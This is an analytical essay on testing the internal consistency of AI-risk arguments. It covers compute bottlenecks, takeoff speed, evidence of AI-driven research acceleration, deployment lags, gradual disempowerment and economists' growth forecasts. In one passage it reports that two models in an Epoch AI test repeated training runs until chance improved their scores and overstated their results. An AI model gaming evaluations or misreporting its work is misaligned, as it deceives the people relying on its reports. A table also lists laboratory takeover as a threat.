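The size of the problem depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if no amount of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity for AI research using two models, with opposite results. In the baseline model, thinking replaces computing power easily, so an intelligence explosion could happen on existing chips. The other model accounts for the increasing computing power needed for experiments on the largest systems, and its estimate is close to zero.

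A further premise could reconcile a shortage of computing power with superintelligence within months. The most promising is that small experiments are enough. If improvements found on small models also work on large ones, a company can run more tests on the same chips as efficiency improves. The author then needs evidence that improvements do carry over, and the second model is a reason to doubt that.

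AI might also choose its experiments better. If human researchers try ten ideas for every one that works, an AI that picked only the ideas that work would make ten times as much progress per chip, but a company could get that gain only once.

The company could get more chips by reassigning those that serve its customers. If half its chips were serving customers, reassigning them all would double the number available for research, but again only once. Building new factories would take too long. (Tadepalli holds the supply of chips fixed for a similar reason.) Or superintelligence might be so close that research at 1.67 times the usual speed would reach it within months. In that case the feedback loop contributes little, and the argument depends on how near superintelligence already was.

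The argument that a chip shortage makes an explosion impossible also has a gap. It holds only if progress depends on experiments at the largest scale and the shortage takes effect before AI becomes dangerous. Tadepalli's 49 percent supports neither side, because the model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the power needed for experiments and training.

Computing power is only one possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also list data, and human labour for tasks that AI does badly, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing. In their model, the strength of the main loop is the product of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. In an invented example, a 1 percent gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability speeds up further discoveries by 0.8 percent. The loop then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.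 If existing knowledge contributes another 0.4 directly, the total is 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1, and progress slows. If AI became more useful to researchers and the second link rose from 0.8 to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. If a bottleneck then pushed the total back below 1, the acceleration would end.

Projections of AI progress may be weakest in what they assume about data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's published methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of large models, anyone who projects past gains into the future has to assume that AI can keep improving the data as well as the algorithms.

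### Early AGI in a world that changes slowly

Many people now expect AGI within a few years but are not worried about AI. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suggests that they expect AGI very early but a very long wait before AI transforms the world. On this view, most of the disagreement about risk is still about timelines, but it has shifted from when AGI will arrive to how soon afterward AI will transform the world.

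Cotra measures takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, which avoids having to define superintelligence. Suppose that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, would the fields then make in each calendar year? On a fast view, not much happens for a few months while AI improves itself, and then the fields make centuries of progress within months or less. On a slow view, AI and robots first have to automate the physical industries that AI depends on, such as chipmaking, but the world is still unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects most sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly, or just to keep it at its old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated.

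How much AI speeds up research affects several risk arguments. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the first country to develop AGI could impose its will on all the others, but if AI only makes research a little faster, the lead would stay at six months.

Whether the sceptics contradict themselves depends first on what they mean by AGI. Cotra thinks that people often water down the term, especially if they expect AGI within a year or two. If a sceptic uses "AGI" to mean a very good office assistant, it could easily arrive soon and change little. But a worried researcher who also says "AGI by 2028" means a more powerful system, so the two do not agree, and the long takeoff that the sceptic seems to predict includes the years between the assistant and that system. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues found that people with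 similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

If the sceptic does mean AI that can do everything a scientist does at a desk, the pairing is still consistent. New materials need laboratory tests, drugs need trials and factories need building, and faster thinking might not speed these up much. Like the claim about experiments and chips, this is an empirical claim that could be wrong, and a critic has to answer it with evidence about how much of research is thinking.

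There is some tension in it, though, because a slower takeoff probably also means later AGI, as Cotra notes. Obstacles that would slow progress after AGI should also slow progress towards it, and a strong feedback loop would start speeding up research before AI could do all of the work.

The formula can be used to estimate roughly how strong this link is. Suppose AGI is three doublings of efficiency away, superintelligence is five more, and the first doubling takes six months. With r at 2, AGI arrives after 13 months and superintelligence 6 months later. With r at 0.7, AGI arrives after 25 months and superintelligence 12 years later. The lower r delays AGI by one year but lengthens the takeoff by more than 11 years. The example exaggerates how much research AI does before AGI, but it shows that AGI can arrive early and still be followed by a slow takeoff if the loop is weak.

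A sceptic who expects AGI in two years and a transformed world in fifteen is consistent, as long as they have a reason to think the obstacles matter more after AGI than before it. One possible reason is that AI development happens mostly on computers, while changing the physical world does not. But the sceptic contradicts themselves by also arguing that a country must race to AGI because the winner will dominate the world. That argument needs a fast takeoff, or at least a new premise about how a modest research advantage would lead to domination.

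The same link applies to people who are worried about AI. If an author predicts that AGI is decades away because bottlenecks slow progress, but also that it will become superintelligent within a week, they have to explain why those bottlenecks would no longer apply.

### What the current evidence can support

The claim that AI progress has sped up and the claim that AI caused the speedup need separate evidence, because fast progress is not in itself evidence of a feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a sequence of AI systems that each help to develop the next. In the model, progress can be fast without self-amplification, for instance because the human researchers are very productive. Self-amplification can also begin before anyone sees an acceleration. If organisations share their improvements, the field as a whole can be self-amplifying even when no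 single company is.

The most striking new data are on loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards and released the company's figures for 13 models, which it tested on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed these figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*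 (2026), a Swedish news article.

These figures support the premise that pretraining at one company has improved much faster this year, but they do not show that AI capabilities as a whole have improved seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages. Techkoll adds that two broader indexes of capability show no break in trend like the one in loss. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve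 may be a measurement artefact, though the blog's author doubts it.

The figures also don't show that AI caused the improvement. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, until the results of two years of human research came together in a single model around March 2026. The company could then use computing power it previously couldn't. This catch-up would produce the same bend in the curve without any feedback loop, and the speedup would not continue.

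There is a similar dispute about Anthropic. METR estimates that the company is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. But capabilities also sped up earlier, when AI agents were not yet good enough to help much with research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of capabilities began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread opened in 2024), argues that this was an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had its own in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, so Anthropic may have sped up because it made the same change in training later.

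That explanation fits the sizes and dates of the two accelerations well, but it does not rule out that AI contributed, because two causes can produce effects of similar size. A third acceleration at either company, with no new training method to explain it, would be much stronger evidence of a loop.

Reports of how much AI helps researchers are more direct evidence about the cause, but they measure different things. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of about two times in one study and four times in Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, and recommends caution about both. Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as many lines of code. None of these numbers measures the speed-up in AI progress, which also depends on computing power and data. Using the code figure to support the premise that "AI has made research eight times faster" would confuse the amount of code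 with the pace of discovery.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents came into use, the gain has been about 9 percent per point. By this estimate, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research was too weak to sustain acceleration in September 2026, though they add that it has been getting stronger. The 9 percent figure comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it could be much too high or too low.

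AI that helps human researchers may still be unable to replace them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did better but still fell short of the human method.

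This is good evidence against the premise that AI could already do all of AI research by itself in the autumn of 2026. But it covers only one method, and both models that had not seen the paper now have successors. Owen and Bye themselves call progress "exceptionally fast". Their result is also compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because people there choose the ideas and check the results.

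The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, makes the boldest current forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By then a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the group's timelines had hardly changed.

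The main reason for the revision was METR's estimate for Anthropic, from which the group calculates that AI progress there is 1.7 times as fast. The group's most aggressive forecaster had given less than a 4 percent chance of that happening by November. The group then used several methods to predict the arrival date, with results from early 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods would be wrong together if Anthropic's speed-up is mostly a late benefit of reasoning training. The method with the earliest date uses only the runs of the group's model that match the 1.7 figure, and others extend trends in Anthropic's own data.

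The group also says that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, while Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on measurable indicators at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75 percent. Both claims can be true if the help from AI is recent, because the first is about how much AI was helping one company in November and the second is about how far the whole field had come by the summer. If so, the indicators should soon start to catch up with the scenario. If they don't, the 1.7 estimate was probably too high, and an argument that relies on the 2027 date will need another reason for it.

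## Checking capability against deployment

Suppose an AI company automates its own research in 2027. Hospitals, banks and power companies would at first keep using the AI they had already bought and learned to work with. Some threats could not arise until those organisations adopted the new system, while others could arise even if nobody outside the company used it. An argument about AI risk therefore relies on some deployment lag, even if its author never mentions one, and a lag that works for one step of the argument may not work for the next.

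### From invention to everyday use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four steps. Invention improves AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion follows as more of them do. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when many law firms start using the tool.

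Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by practice, but the process took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how much companies could expand each round of driving. Many firms also have knowledge that nobody has written down, and privacy concerns may stop them from sharing the data a developer needs.

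Adoption depends on trust, cost and regulation. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in predicting sepsis before a doctor suspects it. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and medical device regulators require some of that caution. Cost is less of an obstacle for chatbots than it was for personal computers, but it still matters where AI needs robots or a refitted factory.

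Diffusion can also require people to reorganise their work. Electricity was slow to make factories more productive, in large part because owners first had to redesign whole factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. Factories adopted electricity quickly but were slow to adapt to it.

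### Is diffusion slow where the stakes are high?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with the longest delays where errors do the most harm. Their main evidence is a list of about 50 systems used to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the methods behind today's language models. Where errors do less harm, they argue, headline figures exaggerate adoption. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

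They also think that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment. On this view, a sudden improvement in a laboratory is not dangerous in itself, and an organisation will not let a system make important decisions until the system has performed well on less important ones.

The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the most aggressive users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption by legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. In a survey of American government employees, 51 percent used AI at least several times a week. These figures are all from 2024 or 2025. Many of these people started using AI without waiting for a hospital or law firm to approve it.

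The second part of the reply is that the rest of the economy hardly matters. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the important users are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and already do so. If AI can improve itself inside those companies, it doesn't matter how long hospitals take to buy a sepsis tool.

The two sides partly count different things. Narayanan and Kapoor count official systems that make or guide a decision, while the AI Futures Project counts people who consult a chatbot. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for mistakes in a treatment plan can ignore the answer, so the 76 percent figure does not show that doctors have handed over their decisions. The figure does weaken the claim that AI must be proven before it influences anything important, because nobody tests a tool that staff adopt privately.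 The reply is weaker against the prediction that institutions will be slow to give AI formal authority. That prediction does not cover armies, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another reply, grants that the original essay may be right about diffusion but denies that this makes AI normal. It argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than about the technology they are adopting. This is a fair complaint about the word "normal", which the original essay uses for a description of AI, a prediction about it and advice on how to treat it. Slow diffusion supports the prediction of gradual economic change, but it gives much less support to the advice that people can stay in control without drastic policies, because some dangerous uses of AI need very few users.

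### What happens between writing code and shipping it

Software is a good place to measure these delays, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40 percent. The cumulative increase reached 140 percent with agents that work alongside the programmer, and 180 percent with agents that work alone.

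Much less of this reached users. The 180 percent increase in coding activity came with 50 percent more projects and only 30 percent more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that still need people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither is a good replacement for the other. At that elasticity, if the two started out equally important, doubling AI effort would raise output by about 21 percent, and unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 percent. Other possible causes of the gap are that agents save their work in smaller pieces and that some recent projects have not had time to reach a release.

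Figures collected by the blogger Philipp Dubach fit the same explanation. Teams that used AI heavily completed 98 percent more code changes, but their review time rose by 91 percent, and standard measures of delivery did not change across more than 10,000 developers. Dubach also puts monthly use of AI among developers at 92.6 percent. Almost everyone in an occupation can therefore be using AI while the occupation's output changes much less than the way people work.

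These results are strong evidence against a premise such as "AI has nearly tripled coding, so it has nearly tripled software". They measure how much of a gain is left at each stage, not how long it takes to arrive, so they don't give a lag in years. They also cover only AI that still needs people to review its work, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if AI took over the reviewing too.

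### How capability and diffusion affect each other

Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of takeoff and the speed of diffusion as separate disputes, because either can be fast while the other is slow. They describe the link between them as contested. People who expect a gradual takeoff usually think capability and deployment will advance together, while those who expect a fast one think the two could advance at different rates.

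Deployment could depend on capability, but further progress in capability might also depend on deployment, as it did for self-driving cars. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that each round of AI progress must wait until people have widely deployed the last. This interpretation is too strong, because they say their argument for slow impacts applies even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. But it is close to their view of applications that have to learn from the real world. *Lab vs. Life* also mentions the counterargument that an AI with superhuman coding ability might have general skills that let it advance in other fields without much feedback.

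However, very capable AI could speed up its own deployment. The AI Futures Project suggests that a company with superintelligence could use it to influence officials and cut red tape. An author can use this premise, but only from the date when such a system exists. If superintelligence arrives in 2030 in a scenario, this premise can't explain why every company already depended on AI in 2028.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence will gradually settle the dispute over diffusion. Fast uptake with little effect on the wider economy would be consistent both with AI staying marginal and with the early stage of a transformation like electrification. An author who cannot establish how far deployment lags behind capability can still work out how long or short that lag must be for the argument to hold.

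### How much deployment each threat needs

The central test is to ask how much AI deployment each threat requires, and who would have to deploy the AI. The table applies this test to five common threats.

| Threat | Who has to be using AI | Lags that fit | Lags that conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover from inside a laboratory | The developer, in its own research and computer systems | Any lag in the rest of the economy | A long lag inside the developer |
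| Misuse by a small group | The group | Any lag among other users; a long one among defenders helps the attack | A long lag before the group gets access |
| Mass job loss | Employers in many occupations | A few years | Several decades, in which workers can retrain or retire |
| Gradual disempowerment | Employers, governments, media and households, in almost every role | Years or decades, if adoption eventually becomes almost complete | Adoption that stops while institutions still need people |
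| Failure of AI-run infrastructure | Operators of power grids, payment systems and the like, with no working fallback | Any lag that ends before the failure | Operators still only testing AI when the failure happens |

"AI spreads slowly" is therefore a reasonable reply to a prediction of mass unemployment within three years, but it barely answers the first two threats. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that dangerous capabilities can matter before many people have them, so safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while labour policy can respond to changes in the job market.

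The first row assumes that a system can get from the laboratory to power over the world without much help. If the scenario includes an army that has given AI control of its weapons, the army's adoption of AI is another premise and needs a separate lag. The second row leaves open how the group gets the system, which depends on how capability spreads to attackers and rivals.

Some arguments use a long lag to explain why defences are weak and a short one to explain why society can't manage without AI. For example, an article might claim that hospitals will take fifteen years to adopt AI security tools, so criminals with AI will break in easily. It might add that within five years hospitals will rely on AI so heavily that patients will die when the criminals shut it down. Under the scope rule this is not a contradiction, because security and patient care are different uses. But the author has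 to explain why the same hospitals would adopt AI so much more slowly for security than for patient care.

Staff can start using a chatbot by themselves, while security software needs a budget and a decision by management. This is one explanation for the difference, but it doesn't produce the dependence that the article's argument requires. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion can still treat patients when it is offline. A hospital depends on AI once it has redesigned its work around AI and no longer has staff who can do without it. That kind of reorganisation took factories decades. To keep the conclusion, the author could move the attack to a later date and explain why defences are still weak by then.

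Narayanan and Kapoor's reassuring argument has a similar tension. They want most protection against misuse to come from defenders, who can use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. But many of those defenders run hospitals or power grids, where they predict slow adoption, while criminals can use AI without a regulator's approval. The argument could still work if a few technology companies can find and fix most weaknesses for everyone, as in their example of Google using language models to test open-source software. Even then, each operator has to install the fixes, so the argument needs a premise about how quickly operators will install them.

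### Gradual disempowerment

Of the five threats, gradual disempowerment needs the most deployment. In this account, people lose control of society because AI takes over their roles one at a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could be an existential catastrophe even if no AI system ever tries to seize power and AI improves only incrementally.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people, and gives two reasons for this. First, people steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. Second, the systems need human work and thought to function, so those in charge have an incentive to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work and thought.

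If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. People who no longer earn wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. AI also produces more of the stories and arguments that people encounter, and the versions that spread best may not be good for anyone. A state that collects its taxes from AI companies and runs its offices and police with AI no longer needs its citizens' labour or cooperation.

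The three systems also affect each other. Today, people can use one to correct another, as when voters demand that the state regulate a harmful industry. If companies with AI gain influence over both the government and the media, that correction becomes harder. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to secure what they need to survive.

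*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a state to countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments have little incentive to look after their citizens because they don't rely on taxing their citizens' work. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The comparison works better for citizens' political influence than for their income. Even there it is incomplete, because Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, though it also taxes its workers.

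The account requires AI to keep spreading, though not necessarily fast, until institutions hardly need people. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this, since a company or country that keeps people in roles that AI does better and more cheaply will fall behind. They also expect regulation to lag behind adoption. These premises are consistent because legislatures, rather than the companies adopting AI, are responsible for regulating it. But the account also requires the state to be slow to regulate AI and quick to use it in its own offices and security forces. That is plausible because a state can buy a system by signing a contract, whereas regulating one takes political agreement. In the summer of 2025, for instance, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

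Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to have the opposite effect. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, so companies will keep people in charge of it, and supervising AI will become a large part of human work. This incentive is strongest while AI makes errors that people can catch. As AI becomes more reliable, supervision costs the same and prevents fewer losses. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if a person has to approve every decision, that person usually becomes a rubber stamp, or the company loses out to a less safe competitor. They hope to rely on lighter forms of control, such as audits and automatic shutdowns. These could keep AI working as its owners intend, but they would not restore the influence of people who own none of it.

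### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios are implausible because people in them hardly resist. He makes the same complaint about Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. He says that in both cases each change makes the next one worse, and that neither includes the reactions that would slow the process down.

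Jedlička can point to many past reactions to automation. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI differently, which would make a worldwide loss of influence less likely. In what he calls a "social singularity", the fear of powerful AI could even cause enough political upheaval to redirect its development before it arrives.

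The omission he identifies is a tension rather than a contradiction, and Kulveit and colleagues do partly address resistance. Historically, even dictators have needed soldiers and police who would obey orders, but they argue that security forces equipped with AI could make protest much less effective. Their argument depends on the order of events. If workers lose their jobs while the army still consists of people, soldiers can side with the protesters.

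A better reply is that strikes work because employers need the strikers, so workers lose this power as AI becomes able to replace them. They have the most leverage early on, when they have lost little and may not be angry enough to use it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that political systems often respond slowly to changes in work, and that institutions may already be badly damaged by the time anger becomes visible. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that people who delegate decisions lose the skill and standing to challenge them later.

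The opposing sides may also be hard to tell apart. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI, and only later with AI that works alone. Many workers would then be using the technology that threatens their colleagues. Jedlička himself predicts that many people will depend on AI for their livelihoods and will defend it.

His historical examples show that people resist, but they are weak evidence that resistance succeeds. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing Riots were often short-lived. Nuclear power, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss for another purpose, would have been a better example, because a public backlash severely limited its use in many countries. But countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead. Giving up AI would be harder if Kulveit and colleagues are right that those who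 hold back fall behind.

Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out. This helps Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that late unrest will fail. It does not settle the matter, because *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. If a revolt restored human control after twenty years, the loss would not have been permanent.

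Much therefore depends on the deployment lag. If AI takes over most roles within eight years, a country that votes every four years has about two elections in which to react while its citizens still matter economically. If it takes thirty years, the country has about seven. Slow diffusion makes the process harder to notice, but it also gives people more chances to stop it. An author who assumes a long lag has to explain why people still fail to stop it. The most plausible explanation is competition between countries, but this only works if AI gives adopters an economic or military advantage too large for other countries to forgo.

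## Checking capability and deployment against economic effects

Assumptions about what AI can do and how widely people use it have economic implications, which an author may not have intended. If firms hand a large part of their work to AI that costs less than people, the economy produces more, people work less, or both. An author who denies both outcomes has to explain what happened to the gain.

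### The arithmetic of a productivity gain

To a first approximation, a new technology raises output by the share of total costs it affects multiplied by the proportion of those costs it saves. This rule goes back to the economist Charles Hulten. For example, if something makes up 2 percent of costs, getting it for free adds only about 2 percent to output.

Suppose labour makes up 60 percent of costs, and over five years AI takes over half of workers' tasks at almost no cost. This saves nearly 30 percent of total costs, so output can rise by about 30 percent, or 5 to 6 percent a year, on top of any growth that would have happened anyway.

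Whether output rises depends on what work the displaced workers find. Suppose an economy produced 100 units a year, of which 30 paid the workers whom AI replaces, and it can still produce 100 without them. If they all find equally productive work, they add another 30 units and output reaches 130. If they stay idle, output remains at about 100, and the 30 units that used to be their wages go to company owners, or to customers through lower prices. If half of them find work that is half as productive, output reaches 107.5.

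Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, equals the hours people work multiplied by what they produce per hour. If all the displaced workers find equally productive jobs, hours stay the same and output per hour rises by 30 percent, so GDP rises by 30 percent too. If none do, hours halve and output per hour doubles, so GDP stays flat. Flat GDP can therefore occur with mass unemployment, but not with a productivity boom and full employment together.

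A pessimist might argue that AI will take half of all jobs and that the country will be too poor to support the unemployed. But the country still produces 100 units, so the pessimist must also assume that the government cannot tax the new owners of those 30 units, or that the unemployed cut their spending so much that they cause a slump. An optimist might argue that AI will make firms far more productive, that everyone who loses a job will find one as good, and that growth will stay at 2 percent, so governments have nothing to prepare for. Those claims contradict each other unless the optimist adds another premise.

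The 30 percent is only a first estimate, because it assumes that AI does the same amount of work as the people it replaced. If AI is nearly free, firms will want it to do far more work than that, and output could rise much further.

### Premises that would keep growth low

The optimist could add that AI is expensive. If it saves only a quarter of the cost of the tasks it takes over, the gain in the example falls from 30 percent to 7.5 percent, or about 1.5 percent a year. If it costs as much as the workers, there is no first-order gain.

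Delay has a similar effect on the growth rate. The same 30 percent, spread over 25 years, comes to about 1 percent a year, which economists could easily mistake for ordinary variation. An author who assumes this delay has to use it in the rest of the argument too.

The tasks AI cannot do might also limit the gains from the tasks it can do, as when programmers use AI to write code faster than people can review it. Displaced workers might add little to output if they move into jobs that already have enough people.

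Output can also go unmeasured, because GDP mostly records what people pay for. Someone who gets free advice from a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300 may be no worse off, but GDP falls by $300 until the lawyer finds another client. This premise applies better to free consumer services than to automation inside firms, because a carmaker that halves its labour costs still sells its cars and statisticians still count them.

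Published estimates differ mostly because of premises like these. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares several. Daron Acemoglu calculates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. He thinks most of the tasks AI could affect are low in value or beyond what it can reliably do. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points, depending on how many tasks firms adopt AI for and can profitably automate. Neither estimate describes AI that can do most human work, so it is a mistake to cite either in an argument about such AI.

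### What economists expect from very capable AI

Karger and colleagues also ran a survey directly relevant to this problem. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

The survey described three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and it outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents. Robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI could match people's current cost and reliability. Respondents were told that the scenarios described capability, not adoption.

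On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent. The table shows each group's median forecast for annual US GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
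| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Each person's overall forecast reflects how likely they think each scenario is. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 2.5 percent, which matches their overall forecast.

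The economists were much less certain about the rapid scenario. For 2045–2049, their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts were 1.0 and 7.0 percent. Karger and colleagues also pooled the economists' full probability distributions, which adds the disagreement between people to each person's uncertainty, and got a 90th percentile of 8.4 percent. The "around 4%" in the study's abstract is for the experts as a whole, so quoting it as the economists' forecast would be a mistake.

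The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, acknowledges that large advances in AI and ordinary economic growth "seem in tension". The economists' most common explanation was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

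### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029. About 84 percent was individual economists' uncertainty, 16 percent was disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent was disagreement about which scenario would happen. So the economists disagreed mainly about the economic effects of capable AI.

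Part of the reason is that the forecasters thought the scenarios would have fairly similar effects. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Since rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to their growth forecasts, this 13-point gap changes expected growth by 0.13 points. Their growth forecasts within the rapid scenario differed by more, with the middle half running from 2.9 to 4.5 percent. If they had all expected rapid progress to bring 30 percent growth, the same gap in probability would have changed expected growth by almost 4 points.

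Karger and colleagues quote an essay by Cunningham (2025) that had reached the opposite conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that published growth estimates differ largely because AI researchers expect AGI (defined there as a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can) and most economists do not. The low estimates consider only recent models, such as GPT-4.

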